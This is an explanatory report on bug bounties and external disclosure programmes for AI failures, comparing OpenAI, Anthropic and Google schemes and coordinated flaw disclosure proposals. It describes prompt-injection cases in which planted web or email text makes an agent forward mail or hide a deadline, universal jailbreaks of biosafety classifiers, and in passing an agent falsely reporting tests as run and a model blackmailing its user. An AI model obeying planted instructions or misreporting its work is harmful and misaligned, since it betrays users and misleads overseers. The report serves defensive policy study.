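# Bug bounties and external reporting programmes for failures of AI systems

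## What an external reporting programme is and how a report moves through it

An external reporting programme is a standing invitation for outsiders to look for failures in a computer system and report them to the organisation that builds or runs it. Some programmes pay for valid reports, while others promise only to handle them. Software companies have long run both kinds, and AI companies adopted the practice, at first for the websites and accounts around their models and later, with many restrictions, for the behaviour of the models themselves. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that asking outsiders is useful because people use general-purpose models in settings that the developers never thought of, and the developers cannot find every serious failure on their own.

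### Terms

*Flaw* is the broadest term. Longpre and colleagues, who built a shared reporting form for AI failures, use it for any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not harm has followed. Twitter's old image-cropping algorithm was flawed in this sense because it favoured slim, young and light-skinned faces. It treated users unequally but gave an attacker nothing to exploit. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists several in AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or a mailbox. One of these, in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, is CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An *incident* is an event in which a failure has already caused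 harm, loss or a breach of policy. In March 2023, for example, Engadget reported that all of ChatGPT went offline after users saw the titles of other people's conversations.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Read literally, the word "unexpected" would exclude some of the most common failures of AI agents, because developers now expect them.

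In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and writes an input that makes a model give answers its safeguards are meant to block. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI launches bug bounty to keep its tech secure* gives the example of getting one of OpenAI's models to "pretend" to do bad things. In a *prompt injection*, a third party plants text that makes an AI agent act against the user's wishes. Researchers often call this an "indirect" prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which an assistant checks a mailbox for urgent messages. Text inside a marketing email causes it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

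A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for valid reports. OpenAI (2023) launched one with rewards from $200 to $20,000 and hired Bugcrowd, a company that manages bounties, to handle submissions and payment. A *disclosure programme* accepts reports and promises to handle them but doesn't pay for them. Anthropic has one on HackerOne, a rival of Bugcrowd. Every programme has a *scope*, the list of systems and kinds of failure for which it accepts or pays for reports. For instance, the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March covers prompt injections that hijack one of the company's agents but excludes jailbreaks.

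### Origins

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Large payments for reports came later. Google paid $6.5 million in 2019, including $201,337 to one person, according to Engadget.

These programmes had no way to handle reports about a model that runs as built but still treats people badly, and Twitter tried to create one. From 30 July to 6 August 2021 it held what Twitter (2021) called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty competition, open to anyone with a HackerOne account. Entrants received the code of the model that had chosen how to crop pictures on the site. Tech Brew (2021) noted that the company had found gender and racial bias in the model in May 2021 and was already moving away from it.

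Twitter still learned from the entries. According to its *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the winning entry showed that the model favoured slim, young, feminine and light-skinned faces. Others found that it rarely picked out people with white hair in a group, and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Several entrants found similar harms, and the bias seemed to be in the core model, which had learned much of it from its training data. The organisers had most trouble with the scoring rubric, which had to be concrete enough to compare entries but loose enough to include harms that nobody had listed. The contest was a one-off, and Twitter would close any report of bias sent to its ordinary security bounty as "Not Applicable".

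OpenAI made the same distinction when it launched its bounty in April 2023. The rules on its Bugcrowd page, quoted by TechTarget, put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless a report also showed a verifiable effect on the security of a service. OpenAI's reason was that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* quotes the company as adding that addressing them often takes "substantial research". OpenAI did not call jailbreaks trivial, but considered them unsuited to a scheme in which a company pays for a bug and then fixes it. It still uses this criterion in its 2026 programme, which may reward flaws outside the listed categories, case by case, if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

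### The life of a report

Suppose a researcher is testing an AI agent that can read web pages and use her mailbox. She hides an instruction in the text of a web page and asks the agent to summarise the page. The agent forwards one of her emails to an address given on the page. This failure falls under the first item on OpenAI's 2026 list. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work that follows among a finder and a reporter (here the same person), a vendor, sometimes a coordinator who acts as a go-between for several parties, and the deployers who apply the fix.

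**Submission.** The researcher has to find the right channel, and many reports get lost before anyone reads them. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers did not know where to report, partly because developers often have two or three reporting addresses. Customer support is a bad substitute. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) warns that support staff may overlook or undervalue a report, or disclose it by accident. The US cybersecurity agency wrote the guide with the NSA and with Japanese, Dutch and British partners.

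**Acknowledgement.** The vendor, or the platform that runs the bounty for it, confirms receipt. CISA suggests two to three business days.

**Reproduction.** An analyst on the vendor's side now rebuilds the page and runs the agent to see whether the email goes out. This is the main part of *triage*, the first review of a report. The analyst needs to know which model, version and product the researcher used, but most forms ask only for the model's name. If the vendor has since updated the model, the test may fail for that reason alone. OpenAI also accepts a hijack of this kind only if it works at least half the time.

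The analyst checks whether the same failure has already been reported, as CISA staff do under the agency's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. This takes judgement with model failures, because two pages with quite different wording may both make the agent forward an email, and it is not obvious whether that is one flaw or two. If the analyst merges a new report with an old one that the company believes it has fixed, the new report will not be investigated.

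**Severity and ownership.** The analyst next rates the failure's severity, based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much it would harm the victim. The analyst must also decide which team is responsible. The model team could be responsible for the agent's tendency to follow planted text, and the product team for its permission to send email without being asked. OpenAI warns that reports may move between its safety and security teams for this reason.

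The handover works less well between companies. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sent several firms the same finding about planted instructions and printed the replies, dated February to May 2026, in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*. GitHub answered that the problem lay in the behaviour of AI tools and not in its own site. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, excludes prompt injections of this type from its bounty. Six weeks after opening its bounty for hijacked agents, OpenAI declined the report under the same clause on prompts and responses that it had used in 2023. The agents in the study were other companies' products, which may explain the refusal. Anthropic closed the report and referred the researchers to a separate address for model behaviour, from which they had received no answer when they wrote up their work. xAI referred them to its safety team, whose reply twelve days later read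 like a form letter and directed anything other than model safety issues back to the bounty. Google filed a bug with the product team, and two smaller firms said they would consider warnings or other protections. Most of the refusals follow from a published scope, and GitHub's has some merit, but a refusal on grounds of scope does not establish how serious a finding is.

**Fix.** Engineers change the product, the model or both. CISA advises vendors to search for other failures of the same class and to let the researcher check the fix.

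If the programme is a bounty, the vendor or its platform pays the researcher a sum that depends on how severe the failure is. Under a disclosure programme, the researcher may get public credit.

**Publication.** In ordinary software, the vendor and the reporter publish an advisory with a catalogue number so that customers know to install the update. CISA urges vendors not to impose blanket non-disclosure agreements or fix flaws without disclosing them. This reason for publishing is weaker for a hosted AI service, because the company changes the model on its own servers and customers install nothing. Cattell and colleagues add that users cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce the problem after it is fixed. Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. In the invented case, another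 company whose agent would forward the same email might never learn of the flaw.

### How model failures differ from software bugs

Several of these steps work less well for AI failures because the procedure comes from conventional software, where a bug normally behaves the same way each time, has a specific location in the code and is someone's responsibility to fix.

Model failures are probabilistic, so an attack that works once may not work again. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at prompt injection against 13 leading models of late 2025. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the organisers reran a selection of the successful texts, many failed on the model they had first worked on, though at least half worked again on the more resistant Claude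 and GPT models. The competitors could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt. But real attackers can make more attempts, and an agent may process thousands of outside texts a day.

An analyst's failure to reproduce a problem once therefore proves little. If the problem occurs in one run out of ten, an analyst who tries three times has about a 73% chance of missing it. Reproducing it once may also prove little, because everyone expects models to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is almost worthless but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is worth having.

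There is also often no single line of code to fix. Programmers can stop an attacker from running a database command through a website's search box by using a parameterised query, which keeps the user's text separate from the command. *ACaM* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in AI agents, points out that a prompt has no such boundary between data and instruction, and concludes that prompt injection "remains open by construction". The vendor in the invented case could filter out the wording on the researcher's page, but the next attacker would use different words. It could retrain the model, which would take longer with no guarantee of success. Or it could require the user to confirm before the agent sends mail, which is ordinary engineering and works whatever the model does. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this last type, which limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text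 away from its decisions. OpenAI's objection of 2023 is therefore much weaker for agents than for jailbreaks, because the surrounding software can often stop a hijacked agent, whereas a chat model has already failed once it gives a forbidden answer.

The same failure can also affect several companies' models. In the competition, one family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Texts that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time, while texts that worked on the least resistant models seldom worked on the most resistant. When ordinary software products share a fault because they use the same library, the library's maintainers can issue one patch for everybody. Separately trained models have no common maintainer, so the researcher has to write to each company herself.

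### The dilemma

Reports have become easy to write. A language model can produce the report in the invented case within a minute or so, with a plausible log and a severity estimate, whether or not any agent ever forwarded an email. Checking it still takes a person, a test account, the right version of the agent and repeated runs. Even automated searches run in good faith produce false alarms that someone has to check. In *ACaM*, the largest source of these was agents reading internal files, which the search wrongly treated as routes for planted instructions. Such a finding looks much like a real one on paper, and a reviewer cannot tell them apart without knowing how the agent is set up.

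A company that checks reports less carefully, or makes reporting harder, will save money but will sooner or later turn away a correct report. Attackers may still discover the flaw independently, as CISA notes in its advice on delayed publication. Some organisations respond by admitting only vetted participants and paying for a short list of failures. Others argue for taking reports from anyone and passing them on to every company affected. A third group would keep the channel open to all but stop paying for reports.

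## The case for narrow programmes with vetted participants

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay outsiders to attack the safeguards that stop their models from helping with biological weapons, and they choose who may take part. Participants apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and try to make the model answer a fixed list of harmful questions. The companies are looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that makes a model answer a wide range of questions it would normally refuse. A narrow jailbreak depends on the details of one question and earns much less, or nothing.

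### Why a developer would choose this design

Failures of AI models differ enormously in the harm they can do. OpenAI's public safety bounty rejects jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. Detailed and accurate help with a biological weapon, by contrast, could enable one user to kill a great many people. That user would need answers to a long series of questions, so a universal jailbreak would help far more than a trick that worked on only one of them. A company that can investigate only a few kinds of report therefore has good reason to start with universal jailbreaks for such questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is based on a similar idea, that the consequences of jailbreaks could grow as models become more capable.

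Judging these reports also takes experts' time, because a model may answer a forbidden question at length but get the biology wrong. In that case the safeguard has failed, but an attacker has gained little. Anthropic explained in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it kept a May 2025 contest invite-only so that it could give participants timely feedback. This reason is modest but sensible, since participants who hear quickly that an approach has failed can move on to another. It would carry less weight if reviewing reports took little time.

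Vetting also lets a developer share things that it could not safely give to the public. The list of questions is sensitive because it shows which steps the company's specialists think a weapon-maker would get stuck on. Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the live safeguards in place. In an earlier programme, announced in August 2024, participants could attack a new safety system so that Anthropic could fix weaknesses before deploying it.

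Vetting also helps a company tell researchers from attackers. Someone who spends a week asking a model for help with pathogens looks much the same to the company whatever their motive. An ordinary user who did this might well lose their account, but an accepted participant has permission. Anthropic also wants to know whether its monitoring detects jailbreaks, which is easier to check when the company knows which accounts are being used for attacks and can look up whether the monitors flagged them.

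The argument for secrecy is strongest while a jailbreak still works, because anyone who can copy and paste can use it. Customers of a hosted model have no update to install, so publishing a working jailbreak would do little for them and would considerably help attackers.

A company that runs a vetted programme can also accept reports from the public. From May 2025 Anthropic also took reports of universal jailbreaks through a public form. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the form included one question about biological weapons for outsiders to try, and that Anthropic undertook to contact successful reporters within seven days but did not explicitly offer them money. In 2023 OpenAI similarly asked researchers to report model safety issues through a separate form instead of through its bounty, according to TechRadar's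 *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. An amateur who found a serious problem could therefore still report it, but might not be paid.

### The terms

Anthropic has raised its top reward twice while narrowing what it pays for. The August 2024 programme offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas, including cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A contest in May 2025 ran for about a week, offered up to $25,000 and dropped cybersecurity. By May 2026 the maximum was $35,000, in an open-ended programme that concentrates on biological threats. The programme tests the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which identify and block dangerous scientific knowledge. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak on a sliding scale, based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and has sole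 discretion over the grading.

OpenAI reached a similar design through a series of short contests. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened in July with a ten-level challenge in biology and chemistry for ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) followed in August. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), launched in April, kept the same top prize but had five questions and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding agent.

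On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned this last contest into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. GPT-5.5 was covered only until 27 July, which left GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope at that point, though OpenAI planned to add later frontier models. It promised to tell the programme's researchers about further changes of scope, so outsiders may not hear of them. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. The April contest paid the full sum only for the first universal jailbreak, but the July announcement does not repeat this limit. Anthropic's practice of paying for each new universal jailbreak seems better suited to a permanent programme, because participants have a reason to continue after somebody else has found one.

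OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026, by contrast, lets anyone send in a report through Bugcrowd. It accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack an agent, of agents performing disallowed actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and of other harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material. It also pays for reports of leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and of ways around its account restrictions, which protect OpenAI more than they protect its users. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top reward at $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible failures reported with clear recommendations for fixing them. Even for these reports, OpenAI decides the amount at its discretion.

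The bounty for ordinary security bugs pays far more. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards so that an exceptional critical finding can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. Good reports now earn a multiplier, because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug and see what it can do. Pogorelec does not mention the safety bounty. If that bounty's maximum is still $7,500, a researcher who gets an agent to leak somebody's email can earn a small fraction of what a conventional bug with the same result might bring. Some difference is reasonable, since a flaw in OpenAI's servers could expose every user at once, but a planted instruction on a popular web page could also reach many people.

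Google's bounty resembles OpenAI's public one. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, it pays for harmful "rogue actions" by AI systems, leaks of a user's private data, theft of a model's parameters, and attacks that cross from one account to another. For example, a calendar invitation might trigger a rogue action by making the recipient's assistant do something the recipient never asked for. Google pays up to $20,000, with more for a flaw in its search engine than for the same flaw in a minor product such as NotebookLM. It does not pay for jailbreaks that only make a model produce forbidden content, or for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Quinn notes in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that Microsoft has also extended its bounty to AI.

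| Programme | Scope | Top reward | Who may enter | Secrecy | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty (terms of May 2026) | Universal jailbreaks of its classifiers, mainly on biological threats | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA, including for fixed jailbreaks | Pays for universal ones |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks on a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA | Pays for universal ones; smaller sums for partial wins |
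| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Anyone, through Bugcrowd | Same base rules as the security bounty, which barred disclosure in 2023 | Excluded |
| Google, AI bounty (as described in mid-2026) | Rogue actions, data leaks, model theft, attacks across accounts | $20,000 | No application listed | No NDA listed | Excluded |

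None of these terms advertises a reward for a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with cyberattacks, although Anthropic paid for such jailbreaks in 2024 and still runs occasional targeted contests within its programme. Under the Forum post's proposal, every company would pay for jailbreaks that give serious help with cyberattacks, as well as those that give serious help with weapons. The developers' own reasoning supports this, because they exclude most jailbreaks for doing little harm, and these jailbreaks do more than that.

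### What a fixed list of questions measures

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty because engineers cannot simply patch them, but it will pay $50,000 for one in its private programme. There it mainly wants to know whether its safeguards hold, so a jailbreak is worth paying for even if no engineer can remove the underlying weakness.

A fixed list of questions makes that possible because everybody knows in advance what counts as success. Twitter's bias contest had no such list, and its organisers had trouble scoring the entries. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early trial in which the company gave participants ten forbidden queries and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. OpenAI's contests also require participants to start from a clean chat, use one prompt for all the questions, and avoid triggering the company's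 moderation. The last condition means the contests test the monitoring as well as the model's refusals.

The company can also compare successes with effort. Anthropic's trial had 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the same ten queries over two months. An ordinary bounty records reports but not the hours people spent finding nothing, so a low number of reports may mean that the system is strong or that people lost interest. With a known group working on a known task, the developer has a better chance of telling which, and can repeat the task after changing the safeguards.

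The all-or-nothing standard can mislead, though. Suppose a jailbreak works on 80% of dangerous biological questions, and each success is independent of the others. It would work on all ten questions in a list on the first try only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). Participants can improve their chances by rewording the prompt and trying again, but a technique that works on four out of five questions could still easily fall short of "universal", even though it would be extremely useful to an attacker. OpenAI's smaller awards for partial wins and Anthropic's sliding scale allow for such cases, at the companies' discretion. A developer that announced only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak would omit these partial successes.

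The same jailbreak would clear a list of five questions about 33% of the time, three times as often as a list of ten. OpenAI cut its list from ten questions to five, which would have made the challenge easier if nothing else had changed. But the model and its safeguards had also changed, and the 2025 questions covered chemistry as well as biology. It would be a mistake to read the results of these contests as a trend without knowing what was on each list.

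Any short list is also only a sample of the questions a classifier should block. A developer that adjusted its classifiers until they blocked the listed questions would do well in the contest without necessarily being safer against others. It could avoid this by changing the questions regularly or withholding some from its own engineers, but outsiders cannot check whether it does so because the list is secret.

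Testing with a list of forbidden questions would miss other failures, however long the list. The contests assume a user who wants a dangerous answer and a model that ought to refuse, but many failures happen to people who want nothing dangerous. A coding agent may report that it has run tests when it has not, and its user may never find out. A chatbot may encourage a lonely or suicidal person in a harmful belief over several weeks. Each reply may look acceptable by itself, and a vetted expert testing the model for an afternoon would have no reason to object. An agent that deletes the wrong files once in several thousand tasks will almost always get through a few dozen trial runs without doing so.

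OpenAI's public bounty could in principle cover some of this, since it accepts harmful agent actions beyond its listed examples. But it requires failures to recur reliably, which makes rare errors harder to report successfully. It also prefers issues with "discrete remediation steps", which disadvantages reports of slow harm to a vulnerable person, because such harm has no obvious patch. The Forum post also proposes bounties for harmful scheming, such as a model blackmailing its user, and eventually for hallucinations, once they are so rare that internal tests no longer find new ones.

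A developer could reply that a bounty does not have to catch everything, and that internal tests, monitoring and user complaints are better suited to these failures. This is probably right for a great many of them. The Forum post answers that when a careful developer's model causes harm, the cause will presumably be something the developer's internal tests missed, and that ordinary users sometimes find such things by accident. Its example is a user who discovers that a new kind of prompt injection has taken over their agent and works out how. This user has found something valuable without applying to look for it, and is unlikely to be among the vetted experts.

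### The non-disclosure agreements

Participants in Anthropic's programme may tell people that it exists and that they belong to it. They may not disclose any jailbreak without permission, even one that the company has already fixed. They also may not reveal the questions, details of the classifiers, anything about the models under test or the names of other participants. Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them.

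The company says the agreement protects "Program confidentiality", which does not explain why the programme should be confidential. There are better reasons, but they support some of the restrictions more than others. Publishing the questions would spoil the test and might help someone make a weapon. Publishing the details of a classifier would help people get round it for as long as it was in use. Participants may prefer to stay anonymous, since criminals might try to bribe or threaten anyone known to hold a working jailbreak.

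The ban on discussing fixed jailbreaks is harder to defend. The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues found that planted instructions often carried over from one company's model to another's, and jailbreaks may well do the same. A developer might give this as a reason for secrecy. But if a fixed jailbreak could still work on other companies' models, those companies need to know, and a participant who wanted to warn them would first need Anthropic's consent. The danger of publication justifies withholding jailbreaks from the public, but not from other developers.

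Outsiders also cannot find out from participants how many people have tried to break the current safeguards, how many jailbreaks Anthropic has paid for or how long each one worked, so they depend on what the company publishes. Anthropic did publish an account of its trial with 183 participants. But a company that controls publication can delay or omit an embarrassing result, and readers cannot tell when this has happened.

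OpenAI's public bounty may not be much more open. SecurityWeek reports that it follows the rules of the company's security bounty, with several additions. When the security bounty opened in 2023, htxt.co.za noted that participants had to keep any bugs they found private. If that rule still applies, people who report a hijacked agent face a similar restriction, without the free access and larger rewards that vetted participants can receive in return.

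### The record of payments

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* welcomes the companies' bounties but considers them too narrow in scope and ambition. It reports that OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded six vulnerabilities when the paper was written, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or rejects, or why, so researchers cannot judge whether it treats them fairly.

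The count of six fits with earlier reporting. Quinn found two rewards on Bugcrowd a few days after the launch, averaging $500, which leaves only four for the following months. The post's start date of July 2025 is more doubtful, because OpenAI announced the programme on 25 March 2026. The author may have been thinking of the biology contest for ChatGPT agent, which opened in July 2025, or OpenAI may have tested the bounty privately before announcing it. Six rewards by June come to about two a month if counted from March, or roughly one every two months if counted from the previous July.

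Both rates are low compared with that of the security bounty. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, or nearly twelve a month. Its payments were also small. Quinn reports an average of $590.95 over three months, when the maximum was $100,000. Most bugs people find are minor, so a low average is normal for any bounty. The $250 is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI underpays, but a payment that never rises above the minimum does suggest that nobody had recently reported anything the company considered serious.

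The post's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems may already be mostly robust. It also suggests that too few people know about the bounty or, less charitably, that OpenAI defines valid reports narrowly to save money. Robustness can only be part of the answer. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, every model failed against at least one attack. A finished product has further protections around the model and may do better. But a product that resists every attack that works half the time can still be vulnerable to one that works on one attempt in fifty, and OpenAI's rules pay for the reliable kind. The six rewards reflect only the reports that met OpenAI's conditions, and there may be many more failures that did not.

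The number of submissions would help settle the matter. Six rewards from ten reports would suggest that few researchers were interested, while six from two thousand would mean either that most reports were bad or that the company was rejecting good ones. Outsiders would need to see some of the rejected reports to tell which. The post recommends that companies publish real examples of accepted and rejected submissions, with reasons, leaving out whatever an attacker could use. It is hard to see what danger would come from publishing reports of agent failures that OpenAI has already fixed.

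OpenAI has since dealt with some of the post's other complaints. The post criticised the biology contest for lasting only about three months and covering a single model in a single product, and it called for larger rewards for the most serious failures. The July changes made the programme permanent and doubled the prize, but OpenAI kept the application and the NDA.

The post proposes a compromise on admission that a developer could accept while still vetting participants. People with no record in the field would get access to a test environment that contained nothing sensitive. They would attack it, explain their strategy and show how they adapted it, and the company would admit those who did well. A language model might do some of the grading. This test would select for skill at breaking models, which an applicant's affiliation measures poorly. It would also cost more than reading application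 forms, and the company would still have to check identities because someone who passed could have bad intentions.

The post also calls on companies to study how much their bounties help, since the effect may be negligible. Only the companies have the figures for such a study, and participants in the private programmes have signed away the right to share information with each other.

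## The case for open intake and shared reports

Some researchers want AI companies to accept reports of any kind of flaw from anyone, and want each report to reach every company whose systems have the same flaw. Most work at universities, AI incident databases or organisations that coordinate software security, although people from Google, Microsoft and HackerOne helped write one of their main papers.

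Companies currently accept much less than this. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 96 (36%) had no reporting channel. Only 48 (18%) had policies that explicitly covered AI failures. These policies usually accepted reports of technical attacks but less often accepted complaints about what a model had written. Among them, 71% covered prompt injection, 45% harmful output, 27% jailbreaks and 17% hallucination.

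Piao and colleagues also looked at 320 recorded incidents involving 47 of the companies. Most concerned content produced by AI systems, which the policies were least likely to cover. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because the incidents come from a public database with contributions from journalists and users, who are more likely to notice an offensive answer than a stolen model. Some companies also take complaints about content through separate forms. Even so, a researcher who finds that a chatbot regularly gives false medical advice may have trouble finding anyone at the company responsible for handling the report.

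### Coordinated flaw disclosure

In software security, coordinated disclosure means that a researcher reports a vulnerability to the vendor privately and publishes it only after the vendor has had time to fix it. Cattell and colleagues proposed *coordinated flaw disclosure*, which extends this practice to all failures of AI models. They first had to settle what counts as a failure, because almost everyone would agree that a leaked password is a fault, but a model that writes violent fiction may be doing what its developer wanted.

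They propose that each vendor publish an extended *model card*, a document describing the model, that states what the system is for and lists the known problems the vendor does not expect to fix within a year. The vendor of an image generator might promise pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias. A report would be valid if it showed the system failing to meet such a promise and the problem was not already on the list.

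The reporter submits sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have given. The vendor checks that the samples support the claim and that the claim contradicts the model card. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. Once the vendor accepts a report, software stores the samples and reruns them on later versions of the model, because a failure that disappears from one version may come back in the next.

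The panel is particularly useful in disputes about statistics. Suppose a reporter submits forty answers that seem to show racial bias, and the vendor replies that they are unrepresentative. The vendor may be right, but it may also hold the only data that could settle the question. The panel could examine this data in confidence. Without a panel, the reporter could only publish the complaint and hope that people believed it.

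A vendor could escape most of this by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the model card for one of Mistral's base models was too sparse for their process, and one of their sample statements puts prompt injections out of scope because the model has no protections. They suggest a "common use" clause, under which any sufficiently widespread use would count as part of the model's purpose, even if the vendor hadn't listed it. This would help, but they don't set the threshold, and usually only the vendor knows how many people use its model for a given purpose. *FLARE-AI*, by Longpre and colleagues, defines flaws more broadly, to include breaches of implicit policies. That makes it harder for a vendor to avoid complaints by saying little, but it also gives the two sides more to argue about.

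### The trial at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest that tested coordinated flaw disclosure in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 people attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its safety filter, WildGuard. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The model card contained deliberately extravagant claims so that participants would have plenty to disprove.

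One participant, who worked on policy, noticed that the model card seemed to endorse using OLMo for legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes made things up. None of the bounties for universal jailbreaks or hijacked agents would have paid for this finding, yet lawyers have already filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot invented. The institute responded by changing the card to rule out legal advice. This may deter careful lawyers, but the model still answers legal questions, so the change won't stop careless ones.

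While reviewing the jailbreak reports, the staff found that they had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a weaker way than they had intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Engineers can fix a mistake like that. A company that excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that they have no discrete fix may not know which ones do until somebody investigates them.

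The trial also showed that an open programme creates a lot of sorting work. Reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage because the failure was not significant enough. Usually the participant had produced a single example of a known type of failure, which might only reflect the model's normal error rate.

The organisers responded by paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then started mass-producing jailbreaks for $50 each, and by the end of the first day the organisers had stopped paying for single jailbreaks. A security engineer who had complained about both the original standard and the later change later won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. His case suggests that some people who submit weak reports can learn to write good ones,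 although he spoke repeatedly with the reviewers, who were in the same room.

A company with an online form could not offer this much help to everyone. It would also receive reports from people with more varied backgrounds than the hackers at DEF CON, so it would need reviewers who understood medicine, law or the customs of other countries. McGregor and colleagues recommend that a vendor that cannot judge reports about a particular use of its model should consider prohibiting that use. This is reasonable for a specialised product, but for a general chatbot such bans would be hard to enforce and would cover many things that customers already do.

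### Flaws that several companies share

A vendor that receives a good report has little commercial reason to tell its competitors. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, argue that this leaves other companies exposed, because similar models often share the same flaw. The results of the prompt injection competition support their argument.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center. A researcher would send the centre one report in a standard format. The centre would sort it and forward it to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including the suppliers of training data, the developers, the sites that host models and the makers of apps built on them. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and deal with companies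 that wanted more time.

Researchers need this help partly because they often cannot tell who should receive a report. A company may build another company's model into its product without telling its customers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a solution in which organisations subscribe to labels on reports. Meta, for instance, would receive every report labelled "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency might subscribe to reports about cybersecurity. A small firm that used Llama could presumably subscribe to the same label and receive reports from researchers who had never heard of it.

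Longpre and Appel also propose that reporters state how often a failure occurs across a set of relevant prompts. A reviewer would then know how many times to try reproducing the failure before rejecting the report.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to put much of this into practice. They first surveyed twelve existing systems for reporting AI failures. Three accepted anonymous reports, nine had some route to publication, and eight coordinated with other organisations. These counts slightly overstate what is open to the public, because one of the twelve is an OECD framework that some governments use internally and that has no public form. Companies may also rarely use the routes to publication that they have.

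The forms ranged from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on MITRE ATLAS's, which collects reports of attacks on AI systems. The table gives details for some of the forms.

| Form | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bugcrowd | Its own | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, HackerOne | Its own | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty | Its own | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
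| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
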